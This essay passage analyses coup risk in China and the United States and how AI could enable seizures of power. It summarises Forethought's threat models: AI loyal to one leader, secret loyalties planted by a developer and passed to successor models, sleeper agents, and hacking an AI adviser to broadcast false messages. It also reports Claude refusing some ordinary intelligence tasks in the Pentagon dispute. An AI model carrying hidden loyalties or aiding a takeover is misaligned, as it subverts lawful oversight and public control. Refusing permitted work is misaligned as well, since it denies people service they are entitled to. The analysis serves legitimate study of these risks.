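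China's leaders have reason to fear both coups and popular unrest, and a security agency strong enough to suppress unrest could also help stage a coup. Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the leadership has avoided much of this dilemma by never building an equivalent of the KGB or the Stasi. The Ministry of State Security and a specialised branch of the Ministry of Public Security each do part of the political surveillance, while ordinary police stations do much of the routine watching with help from informants, employers and universities. The political-legal commissions coordinate the work. The party can therefore watch the population widely without giving any one security chief control of the whole apparatus.

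The hierarchy is therefore unified only at the top. A vice-minister of public security has no authority over state security officers, who may be watching him, and neither he nor they can give orders to the Guard Bureau. The party's discipline inspectors can investigate all of them.

Surveillance protects a regime much better against broad conspiracies than against very small ones, even though real plotters recruit the people least likely to betray them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each recruit independently gives the plot away with probability *r*. A plot with *k* recruits then stays secret with probability (1 − *r*)ᵏ. If better surveillance raises *r* from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance that a plot of 20 stays secret falls from about 12% to about 1%, while the chance for a plot of five falls from about 59% to about 33%.

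### Factions that formed anyway

The best-known recent case of a local leader using armed force for his own purposes came in 2012. Bo Xilai was the party secretary of Chongqing, a Politburo member and a candidate for higher office. His police chief, Wang Lijun, knew that Bo's wife had murdered a British businessman. After the two men fell out, Wang fled to the US consulate in Chengdu, in the neighbouring province. Bo sent People's Armed Police (PAP) units to seize him, but Wang left the consulate after about a day with officials from the Ministry of State Security, who took him to Beijing.

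Bo could summon paramilitary troops for a private quarrel, the abuse that the 2018 reform was meant to stop, but he could not control a rival security service that answered to Beijing. The party removed him in March 2012, within six weeks of Wang's flight, and no force in Chongqing fought to keep him. The next year, a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power.

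Zhou Yongkang's posts made him a much greater potential threat. He had run the Ministry of Public Security and then, from 2007 to 2012, the central political-legal commission, while sitting on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group. When he retired, the party left his successor off the Standing Committee, which lowered the rank of the official overseeing the police and courts. The party announced an investigation of Zhou in 2014, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in 2015 for bribery, abuse of power and disclosing state secrets.

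Neither Bo nor Zhou stood trial for plotting a coup. In March 2012 people in Beijing spread stories online of gunfire and military vehicles in the streets, and the authorities closed 16 websites and detained six people in response. No evidence of a coup attempt ever became public. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court wrote that Bo and Zhou had engaged in political activities outside the party's proper channels. In 2017 Liu Shiyu, then China's chief securities regulator, said that they and four others had conspired to usurp the party's leadership and seize state power. He gave no details and made the accusation while praising Xi Jinping for saving the party.

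Foreign and Chinese media speculated that Xi centralised the PAP to stop anyone from repeating what Bo and Zhou had supposedly done. Wuthnow thinks the Bo case may have made Xi wary, but he doubts that Xi felt an immediate threat, since the reform came years after he took office. Xi was also moving power from the state to the party in many other fields.

A later faction grew inside the MPS. Sun Lijun, a vice-minister, came under investigation in April 2020. When the party expelled him in 2021, it accused him of building a clique to control key departments. Officials linked him to Fu Zhenghua, a former justice minister who had also been a vice-minister of public security. They also linked him to men who had run the police in Shanghai, Chongqing and Shanxi or led the political-legal commission in Jiangsu. In September 2022 courts convicted Sun of bribery, stock manipulation and illegal gun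 possession, and gave him and Fu suspended death sentences, which in China usually become life imprisonment. Within days, social media accounts outside China claimed that the army had put Xi under house arrest. Xi appeared at an exhibition in Beijing soon afterwards.

If the official account of Sun's group is roughly right, promotion within a single hierarchy helped it spread. An ambitious vice-minister could befriend officials who then took over police forces hundreds of miles apart. An American police chief has no comparable way to put allies in charge of other cities' departments. But Beijing removed the whole group without any of their forces resisting.

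These cases support the claim that Chinese leaders can break factions, but it is unclear how strongly. The public hears of a faction only after it has lost, and one that reached the top would call itself the leadership. The winners also write the charges, so they may exaggerate a network of corrupt friends into a political conspiracy, or hide a real conspiracy behind a bribery case.

### The purge of the high command

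Between 2023 and 2026, Xi removed nearly everyone who commanded the armed forces with him. The Central Military Commission (CMC) had seven members when the party appointed it in October 2022. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) gives the sequence of removals up to January 2026.

| Date | Who fell | Members left in good standing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Li Shangfu, defence minister | 6 |
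| November 2024 | Miao Hua, head of political work | 5 |
| October 2025 | He Weidong, vice-chairman | 4 |
| January 2026 | Zhang Youxia, senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff | 2 |

The formal steps took longer. China has two military commissions, one belonging to the party and one to the state. Reuters' *China removes two top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported on 28 August that Zhang and Liu had lost their seats on the state commission, leaving only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin. The party's commission, which ThePrint noted matters more for political control, had shrunk in the same way. The party expelled the two men on 21 September, and its Central Committee confirmed the decision at a meeting in October. That meeting promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but filled none of the vacancies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al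 Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). On 4 November, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reported that only two of the party commission's seven seats were still filled.

The purge went far below the commission. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) built a database of generals and lieutenant generals for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They counted 36 confirmed purges since 2022 and another 65 officers who were missing or might be under investigation, based on their absence from meetings they should have attended. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or became full generals later, 41 fell into one of these two groups. The campaign also reached the PAP, which had only an acting commander early in 2026.

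State media gave both corruption and disloyalty as reasons for the expulsions. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) mentioned only serious violations of discipline and law. LB.ua's *Колишніх топ-генералів Китаю виключили з партії* (2026) reports that state television also accused the two of being disloyal to the party, forming cliques and taking enormous sums of money, and said military prosecutors would take over their cases. In January the army's newspaper had said they "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman of the CMC.

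None of this is an accusation that they planned a coup. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of short essays by specialists, Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge a red herring because the whole senior officer corps has long been corrupt. He also thinks a separate allegation, that Zhang spied for the CIA, is probably false. He thinks Xi either saw Zhang as a direct political threat or took Zhang's slow progress in preparing for a war over Taiwan as a sign of disloyalty, and the two may have been hard to tell apart. In the summer of 2025, commentators abroad claimed that Zhang had sidelined Xi and was running the army, but Zhang's arrest half a year later makes that very hard to believe.

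### Proof of control, or a dangerously thin top

Xi's removal of Zhang is strong evidence of his control over the armed forces. Zhang was China's most senior general and had known Xi since childhood, and their fathers had fought together. If any officer could have rallied others to his defense, it was Zhang, but nobody is known to have tried to protect him. In Naunihal Singh's terms, every officer expected Xi to win and expected the others to think the same. *A New Milestone in China's Military Transformation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, concludes that Xi now has a freer hand to reshape the armed forces.

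The army has recovered from a leadership upheaval before. John Culver, another contributor to the CSIS collection, compares the purge with the struggle that followed the Tiananmen crackdown. Between 1989 and 1992 the CMC shrank from ten members to four, and six of the seven regional commanders lost their posts. The army rebuilt its leadership and party rule survived. Day-to-day command has kept working during the current purge. Lin and colleagues found that orders still passed down the chain of command and that China's military activity in the region rose in 2025, although large exercises started late or were poorly organised.

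But the purge also casts doubt on the party's ability to keep factions out. Xi promoted 35 officers to full general or admiral from 2020 onwards, and investigators appear to have investigated 32 of them. If these men were disloyal, his vetting failed almost every time, but if they were merely corrupt or disappointing, the purge is little evidence of a threat from factions. Taylor Fravel, also writing for CSIS, thinks the purge's depth suggests that dissatisfaction with performance was a major cause. Xi also seems unsure that officials obey him. According to ABC Color, he complained in a speech published in October 2026 that some directives "are not applied or are applied incorrectly".

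The military leadership that remains is also thin. Wuthnow writes in the CSIS collection that the CMC no longer functions as an effective decision-making body. By Lin and colleagues' count, confirmed appointees held only 11 of 52 key military posts in February 2026, acting officers held 23, and about a dozen were vacant. Xi promoted some new generals over the summer, but CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to fill many senior roles.

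While Xi is healthy and in touch with his commanders, a small commission probably doesn't help a plotter much. Controlling Zhang Shengmin would not be enough, because he has no troops of his own. He is a political commissar who ran the military's anti-corruption body from 2018 until July 2026, so he has probably made more enemies than followers among field commanders. A plotter would still need troops near the leaders, the cooperation of the Guard Bureau and a way to keep Xi from contradicting him.

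The danger would be greatest if Xi were suddenly ill, dead or cut off. With a full commission, six senior officers could have disputed a false order issued in his name, and each had contacts who would have believed him, but now there is only one such officer. An acting commander who receives a strange order has less standing to question it than a confirmed one, and he may hope that whoever sent it will make his post permanent. The plot would also need fewer people, making it easier to keep secret, as the earlier calculation shows. Lin and colleagues doubt that the interim leaders could handle an unexpected crisis even without a plot.

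Both readings can be right, because the purge has made a coup against an active Xi less likely and a struggle over his succession more dangerous. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, expresses much the same judgement in the title of *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*. Xi is 73 and has no visible successor. The party will choose its next leadership, including a new CMC, at a congress in the second half of 2027, and most observers expect Xi to stay on.

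### No check on the leader himself

Every safeguard in this system protects the leader from the people below him, and none restrains him. The CMC's chairman has the final word over its other members, and the discipline inspectors investigate only those he allows them to. The Central Committee could in theory choose another party leader, but it has been losing members to his purges. Only 74% of those elected in 2022 attended its October meeting, the lowest rate since Mao's time according to the analyst Neil Thomas, cited in NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). In 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to two to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency, which removed one of the last formal limits on Xi's tenure without a self-coup.

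The remaining restraint is informal and depends on whether senior people are willing to object or act together, as a few leaders did when they arrested Mao's closest allies in October 1976. Culver describes weeks of resistance inside the army in 1989, when senior generals at first opposed using troops against the protesters. The resistance only delayed the crackdown. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near Beijing, refused to lead it into the city. His superiors replaced him, the 38th went in under other officers, and a military court sent him to prison for five years. Culver expects the current purge to produce a force that would not hesitate as the army did in 1989.

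## The case that AI makes either structure matter less

General Xu could refuse to lead his troops into Beijing because the army needed an officer to lead them, and state election officials could refuse Trump in 2020 because certifying the results was their job. American federalism and Chinese party discipline give different people the chance to refuse, but both systems depend on people to carry out orders. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups starts from this dependence. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, whose reluctance to follow illegal or cruel orders has limited rulers throughout history. If machines could do their work, a faction would no longer need anyone's consent.

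Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say their account applies to both democracies and autocracies. If they are right, how a country divides control of its AI systems matters much more than how it divides its police.

| Risk factor | Who gains most | What must already be in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to an institution's leader | An incumbent, or a security chief with forces of his own | AI that does the work of soldiers or officials |
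| Secret loyalties | People who control AI systems | The same, from a developer who hid the loyalty |
| Exclusive access to powerful capabilities | Whoever controls the most advanced AI, in a company or a government | Only that AI, unless the plan is to hack military machines |

"Loyal" here means only that a system puts one person's orders ahead of the law and of everyone else's orders.

### Machines that obey one leader

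In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots would then obey some of the head of state's illegal orders. The army could make this mistake without anyone planning a coup.

Davidson told AXRP that a president who demanded such machines could point out that no drone has ever checked whether an order was lawful before following it. He thinks the Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the army, but its framers didn't foresee robot soldiers, and he wasn't confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid a force that obeyed only the president.

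In the United States, the president could demand this only of the forces he commands. Governors and sheriffs would control their own machines, so power could stay dispersed after automation, though each state would then face a smaller version of the same danger. The National Guard is the weak point because the president can take command of it by federalizing it. Today, the soldiers he federalizes still judge his orders for themselves, a check that would be lost if machines replaced them.

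China's leader already has authority over every armed body, so loyal machines would add little to his formal power, but they would remove the possibility of a commander refusing orders, as General Xu did. Machines could also help a rival general, who would no longer have to win over his officers or hide his plans from them. The party would presumably want its machines to obey only the centre, but then anyone able to send commands in the centre's name would control all of them.

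A milder form of the argument concerns office workers. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the main limit on a president's control of the executive branch has been practical, because nobody can supervise millions of employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, expects AI to apply the president's preferences throughout the agencies to decisions that civil servants now make with some independence. A response in Lawfare describes his imagined "TrumpGPT", a model built from executive-branch documents, as a sort of virtual president.

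Rozenshtein also expects AI to give presidents more emergencies to declare, better propaganda and secret military decisions that Congress can't examine. The mechanism most relevant to policing is automated enforcement. He imagines a single federal system that identifies every visa overstay and generates an order for each. Immigration officers would carry out the orders but no longer choose whom to pursue.

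Some of that independence has been useful. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), an article for the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a president's subordinates have their own incentives and sometimes resist him. It treats the bureaucracy's partial independence as a structural feature of modern government.

A presidential proxy would not reach the Illinois state police unless Illinois installed it. Rozenshtein's argument therefore implies that AI could make the federal government more like a unified hierarchy while leaving the states as they are. The same tools would appeal to Xi, who has complained that officials ignore or misapply his directives.

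### Loyalties that nobody can see

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company might create such a system. He replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then orders those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to the successors it helps build. Eventually an army buys weapons that one of these systems designed or controls. Military testers may examine the weapons carefully, but the tampering happened years earlier inside a company they never inspected.

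Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought called such deception basic and easy to discover. It also thought that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult, because the work would involve so many people that someone would notice. It worries more about a later period, when AI does that work and a company's models are so far ahead that outside auditors can't check them properly. Detection methods should improve too, so Forethought doesn't claim that a plotter would be certain to succeed.

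Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. Manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and several manufacturers would have to collude. Neither obstacle would remain if one company's AI designed and operated most of an army's weapons.

America's separate police forces would not stop this in the federal armed forces, which are a single customer. They would help against a plot that also needed the police, if departments bought different systems.

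China's defences seem badly suited to tampered software because they target people, through measures such as blocking careers and questioning friends. A plot that uses machines instead of recruits also involves fewer people who might betray it, so the surveillance that exposes large human conspiracies would find little.

### Capabilities that only a few people have

Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the best AI. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier. Inside each company, fewer people may be able to use the most dangerous capabilities, as AI takes over research and executives restrict access for security reasons. Someone with a large lead in hacking could then seize others' military machines. Someone with a large lead in weapons design and robotics could build an arsenal in secret, which is nearly impossible today because it takes many workers and a long time.

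In one of the report's scenarios, the army still consists of human soldiers, but most of its officers consult the same AI adviser. A few senior officers with access to the best hacking tools break into it and use it to tell every unit that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In Naunihal Singh's account, plotters capture a radio station for this purpose. A hacked adviser could be more effective, because each officer would receive the message privately from a source he trusted.

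American governors could publicly contradict the false message, which is an advantage if officers believe them. In China, a denial would have to come from the party leadership, which would also be the apparent source of the false message.

Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal machines. He told AXRP that a leader with such access would most likely ask for advice on getting loyal AI into the army. He also expected strategic planning to develop later than coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer during training. Political plans have no comparable test, since they play out over months among people who react to them.

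Competition between AI companies keeps control of AI somewhat dispersed in the United States, regardless of how its police are organized. A government project that merged those companies would end that dispersion, even if the country kept all of its 18,000 police agencies.

### Shared software and the organisation chart

All three dangers grow when many organisations use the same system. If a hundred police departments run one model and someone tampers with it, they all have the same fault at once, even though a different mayor signed each contract. In the earlier model of independent refusals, this kind of shared cause meant that adding more commands gave almost no protection. Departments with different systems would more often fail one at a time.

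Buying from several suppliers may not be enough, because a government could buy drones from five companies and still depend on one AI model. Forethought warns that manufacturers could all use AI from one project to design their products, which might then contain the same software and flaws.

One objection is that small agencies are the easiest to attack. Many American police departments have fewer than ten officers and are unlikely to employ a computer security specialist, while a large supplier or a national ministry can afford a team of them.

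Some invented figures show that both points can be true. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of breaking into each of 100 small agencies, all with different systems, but only a 5% chance of breaking into one well-defended supplier that serves all of them. The agencies with separate systems suffer an average of 30 break-ins, compared with 5 if they share the supplier. But the chance that the attacker gets into more than half of the agencies at once is less than one in ten thousand with separate systems, compared with 5% with the shared supplier. Shared software therefore protects agencies better than varied software against ordinary crime, but worse against a seizure of power.

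Variety in the agencies' computer systems helps only as long as most attacks fail. If AI raised an attacker's chance of getting into each small agency from 30% to 60%, the attacker would get into more than half of them about 97% of the time. Forethought thinks a group with a big enough lead could find flaws in many different systems at once. Even then, the attacker would control only the departments' computers, and officers who noticed could ignore what was on their screens and telephone the mayor.

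### What AI can do so far

Rozenshtein says the tools of 2025 or the next few years are enough for all five of his mechanisms, while Forethought's scenarios require much more. These claims are compatible because Rozenshtein mainly describes a president who gets more out of the government he already runs, and Forethought describes a faction that doesn't need soldiers.

Several of Rozenshtein's examples of existing AI involve sorting information. He reports that 20 people in Project Maven, a military programme for analysing video, do work that used to take 2,000. An AI-controlled F-16 has competed well against human pilots in mock dogfights. The federal government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). That total is weak evidence for either argument because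 it doesn't measure how many of these uses replaced someone who might have refused an order.

Access to the strongest models has already narrowed a little. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public because it judged the model too dangerous. Withholding it makes sense as protection against criminals, but it also gives some people a powerful capability that others lack, which is a mild version of Forethought's third risk factor.

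A plotter would also need AI that reliably followed his plan. Davidson told AXRP that a president who knew his AI was unreliable would be unwise to give it control of an army.

None of these examples shows machines replacing police officers or troops on the ground. Programs can sort video or break into websites, but they can't arrest a governor or guard a prison.

### Police on the street and robots in the army

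A faction with today's AI would still need people to enter buildings, make arrests and hold prisoners. In the United States it would need most state and local officers to help or not interfere. Forethought replies that it is writing about later systems, including robots that can fully replace soldiers, and that coups have often needed only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. That reply is more convincing about seizing a capital than about governing a country the size of China or the United States.

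Software might make officers less likely to refuse orders long before robots replace them. In Rozenshtein's immigration example, people still make the arrests, but each officer sees only the case in front of him. If a faction were using the system to remove its opponents, an officer who would have refused to help might not notice the pattern.

Armed forces also tend to be cautious about handing decisions to machines. Forethought accepts this but expects competition to overcome that caution. If AI greatly speeds up weapons research, a government that fears defeat may deploy autonomous systems before it has tested them properly. This prediction depends on conditions that don't exist yet, and it applies mainly to foreign wars. A country could automate its submarines, which would be of little use in a coup, decades before it automated the troops around its capital.

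Forethought tentatively suggests that governments could forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leave any human uprising to human soldiers, who could still refuse. It also proposes off-switches that people control and that work without the AI's cooperation.

### When a supplier refuses

An AI system can also refuse if its developer has trained it to. Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and reject requests to help with a coup. It also recommends that suppliers write limits into government contracts, which a government can't change on its own. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's Claude models tested how much protection such limits give.

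According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Built In reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. He issued the formal decision on 3 March.

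Two federal courts reached different results under different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", Tom's Hardware reported. On 27 August she made her decision against the designation permanent, ruling for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds, according to MeriTalk.

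But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter because the statute in the Washington case covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system, while the one in the San Francisco case was mostly about hostile sabotage. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it for Pentagon work, but it doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

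The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

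The dispute shows that both suppliers and models can refuse. The company took a stand on the contract, and PJ Media says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. But those were ordinary intelligence tasks, so the refusals reveal little about how a model would respond to orders for a coup.

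A supplier's refusal is also easier to bypass than a governor's. The Pentagon couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could stop buying from the company, while a president who meets resistance in Illinois can't replace the governor. The company's position was much like that of General Xu, whose superiors found another officer. But Anthropic's refusal caused a public argument and months of litigation, and in a real plot such a delay would give other people time to react.

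Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling could discourage suppliers from refusing at all. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. They also noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos for its cyber capabilities. A supplier with a much better product may therefore have some bargaining power.

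The Pentagon's worry is reasonable too. A company that can stop military software from working has power over the armed forces that voters never gave it. It could block lawful orders as well as illegal ones, and a company with a secret loyalty could do much worse.

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the executive branch get Congress's approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. The decision would then rest partly with people the president can't dismiss, although a Congress controlled by his party might well approve his requests.

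## Is control of the national centre enough?

Forethought says a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. If that were always true, America's thousands of local police agencies would offer little protection against a seizure of power, with or without AI. Those who see divided policing as a safeguard have to show that people elsewhere can still change the outcome after a faction has taken the national centre.

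### A coup needs something to take over

Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, argued in 1968 that whether control of the national centre is enough depends on how the country is organised. In *Coup d'État* (2016), the revised edition of his handbook, plotters seize a small but vital part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. They then need the rest of the state to obey them, which is likely only if it already takes its orders from the centre. A 1969 Kirkus review of the first edition listed "governmental centralization" among Luttwak's preconditions for a coup. The others were economic backwardness, political participation confined to a few people and substantial freedom from foreign control.

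China today fits that list fairly well, except that it is no longer poor. The United States is rich, has mass politics and centralises its army but not its police or elections. On Luttwak's reasoning, plotters who took Washington would take over the Pentagon and the federal agencies but would still have to deal with the states. He doesn't seem to regard rich democracies as permanently safe, since he considers in the revised edition how prolonged economic distress might make them vulnerable.

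However, even though officials in a centralised state are used to obeying the centre, they may not obey whoever has just seized it.

### Why officers join a coup they dislike

Naunihal Singh's theory of shared expectations, on which Davidson relies, is an account of how officers choose sides in a coup. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that they joined the side they thought would win, to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. Singh was arguing against two older views. One treats a coup as a battle that the quicker and more skilful side wins, and Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, takes Luttwak as its main representative. The other treats a coup as an election in which officers support the side they agree with.

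Singh calls this a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes a definition of this as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh models it on the "battle of the sexes", a standard game in which two people want to be in the same place but each prefers a different one.

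In an example with invented numbers, two colonels must each back either the government or the plotters. If they choose opposite sides, their troops may fight each other, an outcome both colonels value at 0. One colonel likes the government, so he values a shared decision to defend it at 3 and a shared decision to join the plotters at 2. Suppose he thinks the other colonel will join the plotters with probability *q*. Joining is then worth 2*q* to him and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − *q*), so if he is more than 60% sure that the other colonel will join, he does better by helping to overthrow a government he likes.

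A governor in the same position might be harder to convince. If he expects the new rulers to get rid of him, giving in alongside everyone else may be worth only 1 to him, and *q* would have to exceed 0.75. Despite his independence, a convincing enough show of victory in the capital could still persuade him that resistance was pointless.

In *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), Singh says the example that worries officers is the civil war in Spain, where the 1936 coup neither succeeded nor collapsed. Some officers say they put stability ahead of their own politics.

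### Who succeeds

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which succeeded. Singh grouped the attempts by whether the plotters were generals, the majors and colonels who command fighting units, or junior officers and enlisted men. Almost 70% of attempts by generals succeeded, and lower ranks succeeded less often. He thinks senior officers do better because others find it easier to believe that a general has already won.

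*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) extended the comparison to 2017 and changed the categories. The researchers thought rank was a poor guide, since many armies have promoted far too many generals. They defined "elite officers" as those who already share in political power, as defence ministers, service chiefs or members of a ruling junta, and "combat officers" as all other plotters. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he took part in both the 1952 and 1954 coups in Egypt, but he counts as a combat officer in the first and an elite officer in the second, because by then he belonged to the junta.

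| Plotters | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

The gap is very large and suggests that control of the centre is most useful to people already in it. This fits the coordination theory, but it also fits others. In *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, Sutton (2016) points out that higher rank may simply bring more troops and weapons. Senior plotters may also be better at choosing their moment. People rarely attempt a coup they expect to lose, so a 76% success rate among those who tried doesn't mean an average defence minister would have a 76% chance.

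These figures measure the taking of power much better than the holding of it, which is a more basic problem for anyone using them to judge whether controlling the capital is enough. Albrecht and colleagues count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days, which is stricter than the seven days in the dataset they started from. But a junta that held the presidential palace for ten days while half the provinces ignored it would still count as a success.

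Singh's critics have found cases in which controlling the news wasn't enough even to take power. In Ghana in 1967, plotters spread their message until mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. The Strategy Bridge interprets this as loyalty mattering more than coordination. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers seized the state broadcaster, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer expect to control every channel in a modern country.

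He also thinks Singh underrates beliefs about who has the right to rule. In July 1944 the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but few people believed it once they knew Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior officers were leaning towards supporting a group of rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. These examples are compatible with the coordination theory, but they suggest that officers judge who will win partly by asking whom their colleagues regard as legitimate. That should help an incumbent president or party leader and hinder a company executive or an obscure general.

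Very little of this evidence comes from countries like the United States or China. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counted 29 coups and coup attempts since 2010, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' Human Development Index. Singh told Democracy Paradox that coups are rare in both established democracies and established autocracies, and that researchers don't know why. People there may accept their rulers as legitimate, or the authorities may be good at catching plots early.

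### Five times the centre moved

Because the statistics help so little, this section looks at how five seizures of power went. Five cases are too few to estimate odds from, and well-documented cases tend to be dramatic, since a plot that nobody joined may leave no record. But in each of the five, people outside the inner circle had to choose whether to go along.

| Case | Who had to comply | Who refused | Was there an independent base? |
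|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, July 1932 | Prussian ministers and police | Ministers, on paper only | Yes, but its leaders didn't use it |
| Brazil, March–April 1964 | Regional army commanders | A few governors | Yes, mostly on the plotters' side |
| China, October 1976 | The leaders' guards, then the army and provinces | Officials in Shanghai, briefly | Barely |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Troops and special forces in Moscow | The Russian president, then several commanders | Yes, the Russian republic |
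| South Korea, December 2024 | Troops and police at the legislature | Legislators and some officers | Yes, but it was the legislature itself |

Only the Brazilian and Soviet cases fit Powell and Thyne's (2011) definition of a coup, which requires the plotters to try to unseat the chief executive. Germany's president and chancellor acted against Prussia, China's premier helped to organise the arrests of 1976, and the South Korean president was trying to get rid of his opponents. The other three cases are relevant because an American president or a group of Chinese leaders would also start from inside the government.

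### Prussia: a takeover by decree

Prussia was the kind of obstacle that defenders of federalism have in mind. It had about three-fifths of Germany's territory and people. Its government, led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun, commanded tens of thousands of armed police, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the national army to 100,000 men.

The national government took control of Prussia in a day, on 20 July 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg had signed an undated emergency decree on 14 July that would put Chancellor Franz von Papen in charge of Prussia. Three days later a Nazi march through Altona, near Hamburg, led to fighting in which 18 people died, and Papen used the violence as his excuse to put the decree into effect. A second decree gave executive power to the minister of the armed forces. Soldiers arrested the head of the Berlin police, his deputy and the commander of the uniformed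 officers, Magnus Heimannsberg, and released them after they agreed to give up their posts. Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, had said he would yield only to force, but he left his office that evening when a handful of policemen came.

Neither Severing nor any of his colleagues ordered the police to resist, and some of their reasons were good. The army would probably have won. With millions out of work, a general strike looked hopeless, and a national election eleven days away might improve matters. The ministers were also in a weak position because they had lost their majority in April, when the Nazis won 162 of the 423 seats in the Prussian parliament. Nor could they be sure of the police. Heimannsberg was very popular with his patrolmen and had spoken up for the republic, but many other police leaders were already preparing for a Nazi government.

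Prussia sued instead. In October a constitutional court ruled that Hindenburg could temporarily hand Prussia's powers to a commissioner but couldn't depose its ministers. The ruling made little practical difference because Papen already controlled the police. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry. Within weeks he had enrolled about 50,000 Nazi stormtroopers and other right-wing paramilitaries as auxiliary police.

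The takeover was so easy because ordinary policemen didn't have to mutiny. They learned from the decree who their lawful superior was and whom the other policemen would probably obey. In Singh's terms, the decree served the same purpose as a captured radio station.

An American president has no power to take over a state government by decree, as Hindenburg did in Prussia in 1932, and he would have to take over many states to control a similar share of the country. Prussia had three-fifths of Germany's population, while California, the most populous American state, has less than an eighth of the US population. Prussia's government was also in Berlin, near the national government, so the same soldiers could deal with both.

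### Brazil: governors who joined the coup

Governors who can't be dismissed may support a coup rather than resist it. On 31 March 1964 General Olímpio Mourão Filho sent troops from the state of Minas Gerais towards Rio de Janeiro to overthrow President João Goulart. The governor of Minas Gerais, José de Magalhães Pinto, was involved in the plan, and the state's military police took part. The governors of São Paulo and of Guanabara, the small state that contained the city of Rio, also supported the coup.

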